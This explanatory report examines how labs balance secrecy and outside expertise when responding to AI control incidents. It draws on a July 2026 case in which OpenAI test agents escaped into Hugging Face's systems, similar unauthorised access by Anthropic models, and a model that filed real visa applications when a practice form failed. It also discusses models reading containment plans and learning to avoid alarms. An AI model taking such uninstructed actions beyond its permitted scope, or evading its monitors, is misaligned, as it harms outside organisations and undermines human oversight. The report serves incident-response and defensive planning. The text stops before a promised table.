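# Secrecy and Outside Expertise in the Response to a Serious AI Incident

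## What a serious AI incident is and how a response can fail

Incident response is the work of containing, understanding and recovering from a harmful event while the event is still under way. When an AI system behaves dangerously, the people in charge have to limit who learns the details, since some of them could help someone cause the same harm on purpose. But they may also need to tell people who work elsewhere about the event to get their help. This problem became practical for AI companies in the summer of 2026, when several found that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers.

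The best-documented case began at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards off. During the testing, AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came three days later, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI staff connected the two events on 20 July, and the company said publicly on 21 July that the agents were its own.

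Anthropic, the maker of Claude, then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during similar tests, according to *AI Gone Rogue* by the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026). CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) also reports incidents at Google and Meta. It adds that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened that summer.

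### Control incidents and near-misses

In October 2026 the US federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) issued voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which calls such events control incidents. It defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to set the limits of a task or maintain human oversight. The limits may be explicit or implicit. A control incident can happen in development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

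The definition depends mostly on the word "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If a criminal asks a model to break into a bank and the model does it, that is misuse by a person. The agencies also treat an action as instructed when an attacker has hidden commands in material the agent reads, or has built a secret trigger into the model. The July case counts as uninstructed even though OpenAI had asked its models to hack, because it had asked them to attack practice targets and not a company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) points out that the agents took requests from one another and may have treated these as instructions. The definition does not explicitly settle that case, though it refers to "one or more" agents, and no operator or attacker had instructed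 the group.

The agencies distinguish a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or some information is the target, from a control incident, in which an AI system is the source. An event can be both, but an agent that moves machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without permission has caused a control incident even if no hacking was involved. July's event was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI. Hugging Face could not have determined alone whether it was a control incident, because that depends on what the operator had told the agents to do. A responder who waits to classify an incident before asking for help may therefore be waiting for information that only someone outside their organization has.

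Neither definition says how bad an event must be to count as serious, and the agencies leave severity scores to future work. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes three bands. "Deviation" covers harm too small or too easily stopped to count as a national-level event in US risk planning. "Bounded" loss of control means great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost, and "strict" loss of control means human extinction. The Hugging Face intrusion was almost certainly a deviation on that scale, yet it drew in the FBI, 15 state attorneys general and several outside organisations. The damage done is therefore a poor guide to how hard the response will be. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear threshold at which a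 loss of control should set off an emergency response. A workable test for the person in charge is that an incident is serious enough for the questions of secrecy and outside help to matter if the lab cannot both contain and explain it with its own staff, or if harm has reached, or could soon reach, anyone outside the lab.

### Who is involved, and what the lab does not know

The lab where the incident began has the model, the logs of its behaviour and the power to switch it off, but other people hold much of what else a response needs. Hugging Face had the records of what happened on its own machines, and had begun to reconstruct the attack before OpenAI contacted it. The maker of a piece of software that OpenAI ran internally was in a position to fix a flaw in it for every customer. The agents had also used exposed logins on four other services, whose owners needed to be told.

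OpenAI then brought in outside experts, meaning people who have knowledge a response needs but do not work for the lab. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its understanding of the intrusion. Staff of METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, examined what the agents had done and why. Critics cited by CyberScoop ask why labs rely on such small groups when established incident-response firms exist. The objection is stronger for network forensics, where those firms have long experience, than for reading the reasoning of a misbehaving model, which is a newer field.

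Government bodies arrive in several roles, as criminal investigators, technical advisers and possible opponents in court. Rival labs may have the same weakness in their own test systems and want to know where to look. The public bears some of the risk and usually learns last. Nobody has fully settled who owes what to whom: NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters still to clarify. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI.)

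A lab may need help to understand its own model, as the July case shows. OpenAI's first public account (2026) described the models as intent on obtaining the solutions to their test. After six days on OpenAI's premises, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to care more about learning how the test was scored. OpenAI's August account allows for both motives. The difference matters to responders because a motive is a clue to where the agents might go next. There was also too much material to read unaided, since roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators relied on AI to analyse it and expected that some errors remained in the result. OpenAI's understanding was still changing while the investigators worked.

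Ordinary security practice gives responders only part of what they need. Japan's AI Safety Institute argues that existing incident frameworks do not adequately address AI systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe. Responders may then misjudge how far an incident has spread and shut down far more than they need to. The other expertise they need depends on what the agent did. If it ordered genetic material from a supplier, a software company would need a biologist to judge whether the order was dangerous. If it interfered with a power company's controls, responders would need the engineers who run the power network, who know things AI researchers don't.

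### Four reasons for secrecy

People keep an incident secret for four different reasons, though they tend to cite only safety. These reasons need to be distinguished because they differ in whom the secrecy protects and who can be told.

Preventing misuse is the reason for secrecy that everyone has the most cause to respect. Spreading true information can be dangerous, a risk known as an information hazard, and the clearest example is information about an unrepaired software flaw. OpenAI privately reported the flaws its models had found to the software's maker so that the maker could repair them. Once customers have installed the repair, much of the danger has passed and there is less reason for secrecy. Preventing misuse is also no reason to hide the flaw from the people who must fix it.

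Trade secrecy protects the lab, which has a fair interest in keeping its training methods from competitors. The report by Wijk and colleagues, for example, notes that OpenAI removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, for intellectual property reasons. But such details can help explain why a model misbehaved, so withholding them can hinder people trying to prevent the next incident. A lab can often show them safely to an investigator under a confidentiality agreement.

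Legal exposure is harder to handle. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve its records and warning of court sanctions if it did not. Alabama then issued a subpoena, which the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced the same month. Cohen and colleagues also ask whether a company could be liable under the main US anti-hacking law when the hacker is its own autonomous agent.

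A company in that position has reason to route its inquiry through lawyers, because legal privilege, the rule that keeps certain communications between lawyer and client out of court, may then cover the findings. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) attributes the dominant role of lawyers in responses to cyberattacks partly to this hope of confidentiality. But sharing the findings can forfeit the privilege, even if the recipient is trustworthy. The law firm Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) gives the example of a privileged document reaching an insurer, and a guide on JD Supra, a site for legal articles, gives the same warning about regulators and law enforcement. To reduce this risk, the guide suggests limiting the legal memoranda to a few readers and giving everyone else separate factual updates, an arrangement that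 a responder can insist on from the first day.

Finally, secrecy for state security protects a government's sources, methods and advantages over its adversaries. This reason for secrecy would apply if an AI agent had entered a military network, or if an intelligence agency had learned of the incident by means it wished to hide. The lab may then have no say over who can know, and even an expert it trusts may lack the clearance the law requires.

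To tell the reasons for secrecy apart in a meeting, it helps to ask what harm would follow if a specific person knew a specific fact. "Someone could repeat the attack" and "we could lose a lawsuit" are both honest answers, but they justify different degrees of secrecy.

### Leaks and coordination failures

A response can go wrong in two ways that bear on secrecy. A leak occurs when restricted information reaches someone not cleared to have it, whether by disclosure, theft, accident or inference. Inference is easy to overlook. For example, if a lab suddenly hires three virologists, observers may guess that it is dealing with a problem involving viruses. A coordination failure is harm that occurs because people who needed information, or one another's help, did not get it in time.

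In July 2026, the attorneys general quoted press reports in which four people familiar with OpenAI's practices said employees were struggling to keep up with the data from its tests. Those people probably spoke without permission, which would make this a leak. The visible harm to OpenAI was legal and reputational. The leak did not give attackers a method, and it helped officials ask better questions.

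The coordination failure did more damage. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages it should not have been able to exchange, and agents reaching the internet against the rules. When security staff opened an incident on 5 July over a related breakdown, those leading the response did not know what the earlier observation meant. They fixed the problems they could see, and the tests resumed. Within the week, agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI blames weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings, not secrecy, and concedes that some of the signals should have prompted an earlier response. The company had the relevant information some six weeks before the intrusion, but nobody can be sure that a better-informed team would have prevented it.

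There was a second gap, between the companies. Hugging Face had the victim's evidence, while OpenAI had the means to stop the agents at their source. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had gone to the FBI.

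Limiting who knows about an incident reduces the risk of a leak, but it may exclude the person who would have recognised the problem. Responders are likely to worry more about leaks, because a leak makes the news and often has an identifiable culprit, while the failure to call a specialist goes unrecorded. Fear caused by one leak can also shape later responses. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) reports that after a US court ordered a company to give its forensic report to the people suing it, lawyers elsewhere cut back on written findings, which made it harder for both the hacked firms and others to prevent further attacks.

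### When the trade-off is false

Responders can sometimes get outside help while giving up little secrecy. OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, on terms that let it remove non-public information before they published. Three people learned a great deal, and the response gained a second reading of the evidence. Telling the software maker about its flaw was even more worthwhile, since silence would have left its customers exposed. Withholding information can also be pointless when the other party already has it, as Hugging Face does with anything recorded in its own logs.

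The affected company wanted to go much further. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and for the release of the details so that the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported similar pressure growing. The case for telling defenders is strong, but it does not by itself justify publishing an unrepaired flaw, because a public release reaches attackers on the same day. Informing defenders still conflicts with keeping information from attackers when too many people need the information to vet them all, or when nobody can vet them in time.

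Confidential sharing depends on a few old practices. Need-to-know is the rule that people receive only the information their task requires. It works less well in a new kind of incident than in routine tasks, because the person deciding what a specialist needs may not understand the specialist's subject. Compartmentalisation divides a secret among groups so that few people see the whole. One team might know the software flaw, another the model's training, and a third the list of victims. A single leak then reveals less, but someone has to see information from all the groups, or they will all miss the pattern. Reading someone in means formally giving them access to restricted information, usually with a signed duty of confidence. The lab then has a list of who knows what, and the newcomer knows what they may repeat.

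Briefing outside experts on confidential information takes time, which is a reason to arrange it before an incident. The October guidance lists partnership with outside auditors and evaluators under preparation. Stopping a dangerous agent usually cannot wait for outsiders to be briefed. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

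Once the activity has stopped, or while the attempt to stop it continues, the other decisions come in a rough order. The responder sorts the information by the harm it could do, then estimates how much each additional person adds to the risk of a leak and what the response would lose by keeping specialists out. The responder then organises the work so that outsiders can join it, and settles the terms on which investigators enter the lab. Governments, affected companies and rival labs need to be told, each at a suitable time, and scientists and officials abroad may need to be told too. Most plans leave telling staff and the public, and deciding to end the secrecy, until later. Real incidents don't follow this order. OpenAI, for example, had told Hugging Face and the public by 21 July, but agreed terms with its outside investigators only on 29 July.

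## Sorting the information by the harm it could do

The file on an incident may hold a working password, a transcript of the model's reasoning, the name of an affected company and an email in which a manager dismissed a warning. If the responder withholds the whole file because of the password, nobody outside can use the rest. Sorting the contents before deciding whom to tell makes sense, because most people who could help need only part of them.

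### How true information does harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) sorts the risks of spreading true information partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard is specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that a capable person could develop without being given the details, and sometimes proof that something is possible is enough to create one. An attention hazard arises when somebody points to one dangerous option among many that are already public. Attackers have a vast number of options to search through, so a defender who announces the most worrying one shortens their search.

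In an AI incident, code that exploits a software flaw is a data hazard. The news that a certain kind of attack works is an idea hazard, and deleting the code from a report doesn't remove it. Stating in a press release which of forty well-known weaknesses the agents chose creates an attention hazard, even though anyone could have looked up all forty.

Bostrom also includes a category for embarrassment. Damage to a firm's reputation can cost billions of dollars, and fear of embarrassment can stop people from speaking frankly. He cites a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which found evidence that members voiced less dissent after the Fed adopted a policy of publishing detailed transcripts. This supports letting responders argue in private during an incident, but it is a much weaker reason to hide what they decided.

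Bostrom's paper is a catalogue of harms, and he does not try to weigh them against the benefits of openness. He thinks the best response to a hazard is often to do nothing, and he warns that clumsy suppression can backfire because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the secret is valuable.

For the weighing, a responder can borrow from biology. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on research that others could misuse. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) lists four attributes that count in favour of restricting a finding:

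- It creates a risk of substantial harm.
- The harm could come soon.
- Countermeasures are missing or weak.
- Misuse would take little further information, and only skills and materials that are easy to get.

A working exploit for an unpatched flaw in popular software has all four attributes. It loses the third once most customers have installed the patch. The board adds that the attributes interact, and that a grave enough risk under the first can be decisive on its own.

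### The Traffic Light Protocol

Recipients also need a short instruction on how widely they may share the information. For this, cybersecurity teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of four labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams. The definitions below come from FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, version 2.0.

TLP:RED information is for the individual recipients only. If someone shares it in a meeting, only the people present may have it. They can't tell a deputy or an employer, so RED is a poor choice for anything that takes a team to fix.

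TLP:AMBER lets recipients share information with people in their own organisation and its clients who need it to protect themselves or prevent further harm. Clients are anyone who receives cybersecurity services from the organisation, so a large security firm could properly pass an AMBER warning to many companies. A source that doesn't want this must mark the information TLP:AMBER+STRICT, which restricts it to the recipient's organisation.

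TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a community, but not through publicly accessible channels. Unless the source defines the community, recipients should assume it means cybersecurity and defence professionals. That default would exclude biologists and many AI researchers, so a lab should specify the community.

TLP:CLEAR sets no limit. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA carries this label on its pages.

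A recipient who wants to share information more widely than its label allows must ask the source for explicit permission. CISA points out that the labels have no legal force, so a lab that wants to enforce secrecy needs a signed agreement as well. The labels also set no rules for storage or encryption. The source may add its own restrictions, and in an AI incident an obvious one is a ban on pasting the material into AI tools.

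FIRST allows a source to use RED or AMBER to protect an organisation's reputation, as well as its operations or people's privacy, so a RED label does not prove that the contents are dangerous. The responder should write the reason next to the label, so that a later reader can tell whether the information is dangerous or only embarrassing.

### A default for each kind of information

The table applies these ideas to the information a lab is likely to hold. Its defaults are judgements, and a responder should depart from them when the facts differ.

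| Information | Who could misuse it | How fast its sensitivity fades | Who needs it | Default label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched vulnerabilities | Criminals, hostile states, other AI agents | Sharply, once most users install the repair | The software's maker, then its users | AMBER+STRICT |
| Credentials (passwords and access keys) | Anyone who gets them | At once, when the owner cancels them | The account's owner, who must know which login to cancel | AMBER+STRICT for the warning; never send the credential |
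| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Anyone with the computers to run the model | Slowly, as newer models overtake it | Almost nobody outside the lab | No distribution |
| Dangerous scientific content | People with laboratory skills, or with a model that supplies them | Slowly or never | A few vetted specialists and officials | RED |
| Raw model reasoning | Attackers looking for methods, rivals copying the model | Unevenly, depending on what it contains | Investigators | AMBER+STRICT |
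| Training details | Rival labs | Over months or years | Investigators looking for the cause | AMBER+STRICT, under contract |
| Warning signs that others could look for | Mainly a model trying to avoid detection | Slowly, though defenders gain most from them early | Other labs, affected companies, hosting firms | GREEN |
| The fact and scale of the incident | Attackers, while the weakness remains open | Within days of containment | Affected parties and governments, then everyone | AMBER, then CLEAR |
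| Merely embarrassing matters | Nobody, in the sense of causing physical or technical harm | Not applicable | Investigators and regulators | None on safety grounds |

AMBER+STRICT fits vulnerabilities better than RED, because the engineer who receives the report at the software company has to tell the colleagues who will write the fix. Embargoes, which keep a flaw private until a set date, add a time limit.

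The two rows on model weights and credentials are mostly a reminder that some things don't need to be sent to anyone. Outsiders who must study a model can do so on the lab's machines.

Dangerous scientific information is harder to share with the right people, because a software company may not know any suitable specialists. This category would also include the cryptographic weaknesses that AI labs reported to the US government in 2026. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a government coordinator to receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass the important ones to agencies able to prepare defences, before the public hears of them. A lab without such a contact will have to find one during the incident.

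A transcript of raw reasoning may contain a password on one line, details of an unrepaired flaw on the next, and then several pages that could harm nobody. The label in the table applies to the unsorted transcript. The harmless pages can be shared more widely once somebody has read the transcript and separated them out.

Labs probably over-restrict warning signs more often than any other class of information, since warning signs tend to be in the same documents as the methods. The advice "Check whether your test agents are exchanging messages" is useful to every lab, and a criminal would learn very little from it. But the exact threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm belongs under a stricter label.

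### Writing a version that more people can read

Responders can also divide the information by what each audience has to do with it. The public needs to know whether the lab has paused access to the model, why there is an investigation, who is running it and when the next update will come. Outside evaluators and officials need a much fuller account of what the model did, including where the lab's own staff disagree. The details that would let someone repeat the attack should go only to people who are assessing or building a fix, under security that fits the risk. The last two groups will sometimes overlap, because an evaluator who has to judge whether a dangerous capability is real may need to see the method.

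Each audience below the top level then gets a sanitised version, which keeps the useful warning and drops the dangerous detail. Writing this version from scratch is easier than blacking out lines in the original. The writer starts with what the reader should do and adds only the facts the reader needs to do it.

Suppose an AI agent has used a company's account to order genetic material from a supplier. The full record contains the sequence, the account details and the reason the supplier's screening missed the order. A warning to other suppliers could read: "Between 3 and 9 May an AI agent placed orders in the name of a real company without its knowledge. Please telephone the customer before shipping any order from an account opened that week." Suppliers can act on this immediately, even though it leaves out the sequence, the gap in the screening and the name of the organism, which would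 create an attention hazard. The firms that write the screening software need a separate, more tightly restricted message about the gap.

Before the draft goes out, a defender who has not seen the original should check that the warning is still usable, and someone who knows the attack well should try to rebuild it from the sanitised text and whatever is already public.

It also helps to tell readers how much is missing. When METR (2026) published its staff's investigation of the July agents, it stated on the first page that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. Readers still have to take the investigators' word for this, but they know what claim they are relying on.

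A sanitised report may not keep details secret for long. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several incidents, including one in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), Anthropic told the department on a Thursday and the next day published a report that did not name the affected systems. By the end of that same day, a State Department official had given the details to the news site Axios.

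Little harm seems to have followed, and the omitted name was of little use to an attacker anyway. But to keep a detail out of the news, a lab has to agree with the affected party on what both will leave out. The most useful lesson for other labs was that an agent may turn to a live system when the practice one breaks, and that didn't need to be kept secret.

### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt to publish a finding but share its details only with selected people failed. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the small number of people known to have caught it, but it did not pass between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altering the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for humans. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. *Principals, Agents,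 and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that Fouchier also announced his result at an influenza conference, so the idea was public before anyone tried to restrict the data.

In December 2011 NSABB recommended that neither paper appear in full. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the vote was unanimous. The board wanted the journals to publish the conclusions without the information needed to repeat the experiments. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power to insist. The editors agreed in principle, on the condition that the government find a way to get the full text to the researchers and health officials who needed it.

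In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 experts, most of them flu researchers, to Geneva, where they decided that redaction was "not viable" for the two H5N1 papers. Their statement, given in The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012), mentions how hard it would be to quickly create and regulate a system for sharing the redacted details under so many national and international laws. The experts preferred to delay both papers and then publish them whole, according to UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012). The biodefence expert Richard Ebright put it more bluntly in Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, saying there was little to gain from redacting the papers because many flu researchers had already seen them.

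NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts, and reversed itself. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's after further changes. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the majority no longer thought the data would allow misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and airborne among ferrets. New evidence from the field suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for a pandemic strain. Members also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding information that could protect them. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper could immediately be used for harm, and that existing surveillance was too weak to benefit much from it. CIDRAP's *WHO offers some guidance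 on risky H5N1 studies* records that both studies came out in full in May and June.

The reversal had more than one cause, so the episode doesn't prove that selective release can't work, though people sometimes cite it as proof. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes Ken Berns, a board member, as saying that "they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international channel to the people who needed the details and no agency would take the job on. In its official findings, the board put more weight on the new evidence. Both explanations are probably true. The majority and the dissenters agreed that the world badly needed a mechanism for controlled access, and in November the board was still describing the choice as a binary one between open publication and something like classification.

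The case shows that such a mechanism is hard to improvise. The government had about four months between the two recommendations, and an incident responder may have only days. But the responder often has far fewer people to inform, since a software flaw may concern a single company at first, whereas the flu data mattered to health officials around the world.

A later case went better. Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins such as ricin so that DNA suppliers' screening systems missed them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* recounts how they worked in confidence with partners for ten months on methods and repairs, and delayed publication until suppliers had widely adopted the repairs. *Science* published the paper in October 2025, and the sensitive data and code were sorted into tiers by how dangerous they were. Researchers who want access apply to IBBIS,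 a biosecurity nonprofit, and state who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. An expert committee reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement. An endowment from Microsoft pays for running the arrangement, which includes rules for declassifying the material when the risk subsides.

Microsoft's account comes from its chief scientist and omits how many people have applied and whether anything has leaked. Even so, it answers the 2012 objection that nobody would take on the job. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* proposes similar tiers for the tools themselves. But the Microsoft project began in late 2023 and took about two years to reach publication, so a lab that wants to release details selectively during an incident needs a gatekeeper, agreements and a list of vetted people before the incident starts.

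### When the AI system is one of the readers

All these labels assume that the recipients are human. In a control incident, the system under investigation may have access to the lab's email, chat or shared documents, and the July events included a compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. If the system can read the containment plan, it might act before the responders do. Responders should assume that it can read what they write until they have confirmed that it can't.

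Responders should discuss containment in person, by telephone or on devices and accounts that the lab's agents have never been able to reach. They should cut the agents' access to internal tools early and avoid using a network to announce when it will be shut down. They should also keep containment plans from AI assistants, including those that summarise meetings or search company files, and especially from any that run on the model in question.

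A team that gives up its AI tools will take longer to understand the incident. A reasonable compromise is to use a different model on a machine cut off from the network, and to send its output only to people. Somebody also has to keep a list of who is on the new channel, or the move will shut out colleagues by accident.

Publication raises a slower version of the problem, since developers may train later models on whatever a lab puts on the open web. A detailed account of which actions set off an alarm could teach a future model to avoid those actions. Transcripts of an agent deceiving its overseers might also give the model an example to imitate, a risk that resembles what Bostrom calls a template hazard. He was writing about people and their role models, and it is uncertain how far the worry extends to AI. However, the same transcripts are valuable to researchers trying to prevent such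 deception.

GREEN is the widest label that rules out public channels, so it is sensible to share alarm thresholds and complete transcripts no more widely than that. The lab can still publish its findings in ordinary prose. It can also add a distinctive string of characters to the document, as the makers of some AI tests do. Developers can use the string to filter the document out of their training data, but this works only if they cooperate.

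### Over-classification

Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He quotes an essay by Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to deeper secrets gives insiders status, and that it is no surprise if they come to see publication as a danger. An incident team could come to think the same way, particularly when a RED label also hides someone's mistake.

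A reviewer who suspects over-classification can start with labels that have no written reason or no review date. Other signs are a long document labeled RED because of one paragraph, and a secret that the affected company already has in its logs. If the share of restricted items keeps rising after the lab has contained the incident, the team is probably over-classifying. The most direct check is to ask someone outside the response, but cleared to see the material, to review a random sample of perhaps twenty restricted items and explain who could use each one to cause harm, and how. If that person can't explain this for an item, it should move down a level unless the team can.

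The team may reply that nobody can judge sensitivity well in the first hours, and the bird flu dispute supports them. NSABB's members had complete manuscripts, expert advice and weeks to think. They still voted unanimously against publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, then a few months later voted unanimously for publishing a revised version. The board said that such assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments". AI capabilities may be no easier to judge. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed complained that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Releasing information is also irreversible, while a lab that withholds it can still release it later.

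This is a good reason to begin with strict labels on methods, weights and dangerous science, but not to withhold warning signs, which are most valuable while nobody yet understands them. The messages between agents that OpenAI staff noticed in May were one such sign. Early warnings should go out quickly to those at risk, and should separate what people saw from what they think it means. The strict labels should lapse after a day unless someone renews them and writes down why. If the only reason is that nobody has had time to read the item, the responder should write that down and have someone read it next.

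## Estimating the risk of a leak before telling more people

Once the responder has sorted the file, some of it will still be dangerous, and the next decision is how many people to trust with that part. A rough calculation helps, mainly by making everyone state their assumptions.

### How the risk grows

Suppose each person who knows a secret has the same small chance of leaking it on any given day, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody leaks is then everyone's chance of staying silent on each day, all multiplied together. The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

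P = 1 − e^(−Npt)

N is the number of people who know, t is the time in years, p is the yearly leak rate per person, and e is the constant, about 2.718. Statisticians call this a constant-hazard model because p stays the same throughout.

Suppose a lab has to keep a software flaw secret for 14 days while the software's maker repairs it. Twenty people know about the flaw, and the lab is considering telling forty specialists. Suppose also that p is 5% a year, which means that twenty people keeping a secret for a year would produce one leak on average. All these inputs are assumptions, and the 5% is a guess. With 20 people, Npt is 20 × 0.05 × 14/365, or about 0.038, and the chance of a leak is about 3.8%. With 60 people, the chance is about 10.9%, so the extra forty add about 7.1 percentage points.

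The formula multiplies the number of people by the number of days they keep the secret, so it is convenient to count person-days. Sixty people who keep a secret for just under five days run the same risk as twenty who keep it for 14. Specialists who speed up the repair therefore offset some of the risk they bring. If the additional forty people join after four days instead of at the start, the total falls from 840 person-days to 680 and the risk to 8.9%. Over a full year, the chance of a leak would be 63% with twenty people and 95% with sixty, so a lab that needs a year of secrecy should prepare for a leak as well as try to prevent one.

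### Evidence from secrets that came out

The best-known attempt to estimate p from real events came from a study of conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know whether something like a faked Moon landing could have stayed secret. He used three secrets that insiders had exposed:

- PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Grimes allowed for 30,000 people over 6 years.
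- The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated after penicillin was known to work. He allowed for 6,700 people over 25 years.
- Unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory, for which he allowed 500 people over 6 years.

He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out, and solved for p. The first two cases gave about four leaks per million people per year, and the FBI case gave 245 per million. He used the lowest figure in his main calculations.

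At that rate, sixty people would have about one chance in 100,000 of leaking within two weeks, but no responder should rely on this estimate. Grimes wanted to be generous to the conspirators, so he counted the NSA's whole staff as knowing about PRISM, which lowers the estimated rate per person. This suits an argument that large conspiracies fail even under favourable assumptions, but a responder needs to err towards overestimating the risk. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, says the number who knew could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If it was thirty, the same method gives a rate of about 0.4% per person a year, a thousand times higher.

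The sample is also biased the other way, because it can't include secrets that never came out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes this objection and adds that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers had published their results in medical journals, while Snowden took enormous personal risks to reveal PRISM. Grimes concedes that using exposed cases may push his estimate up, but thinks his inflated headcounts more than make up for it. It is hard to say who is right with only three cases and guessed headcounts.

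The most useful criticism for a responder comes from the philosopher M Dentith, whom Hagen cites. Dentith points out that none of the three people who exposed these secrets had taken part in the wrongdoing. They worked in or for the institutions and found out about it. N should therefore include the assistants, system administrators and colleagues who could come across the material, as well as the people the lab has formally read in.

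Grimes's formula is also slightly different from the one above, and it would mislead a responder who borrowed it. In place of Np it uses 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance of at least one leak in a year, which can never exceed one however many people know. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, sets out the derivation step by step. The two formulas nearly agree when Np is tiny, but not in the example. There, Grimes's version, with time in years, gives 2.4% for twenty people and 3.6% for sixty, so the extra forty seem to add little risk. The answer also changes with the unit of time. In 2016, working in years, Grimes calculated that a conspiracy of 714,000 drug-company staff would take more than three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, counted in weeks and got 45 weeks for a group of about 887,000.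 That difference is much too large to be due to the extra people.

The original paper also made a plainer mistake by showing the chance of exposure rising and then falling for groups that shrank as members died. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that a cumulative probability cannot fall. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the formula by adding up the risk as the number of people changes, as counting person-days does. The results for groups of constant size did not change.

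So there is no measured value of p to use. The 5% in the example is about 200 times the FBI figure and 12,000 times the PRISM figure, and it may still be too low for a newsworthy incident among people who have just met. Grimes also estimated only leaks large enough to expose a whole scheme, whereas one careless message could give away a software flaw. But as Ross observes, the usual reasons for expecting big secrets to come out do not show that they come out quickly, and a responder may need secrecy for only two weeks. It is sensible to try several values of p and see whether the decision changes.

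### When extra experts are worth the risk

Let H be the harm that containing the incident would avoid, L the harm a leak would do, and g the amount by which the forty specialists would raise the chance of containment. On average, admitting them avoids harm of g × H and adds harm of 0.071 × L. The lab should admit them if

g × H > 0.071 × L

If a leak would do one fifth as much harm as failing to contain the incident, g has to be more than about 1.4 percentage points. This means the specialists have to turn failure into success in more than about one such incident in seventy.

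The table gives the gain needed under other assumptions, still for forty people joining twenty over 14 days.

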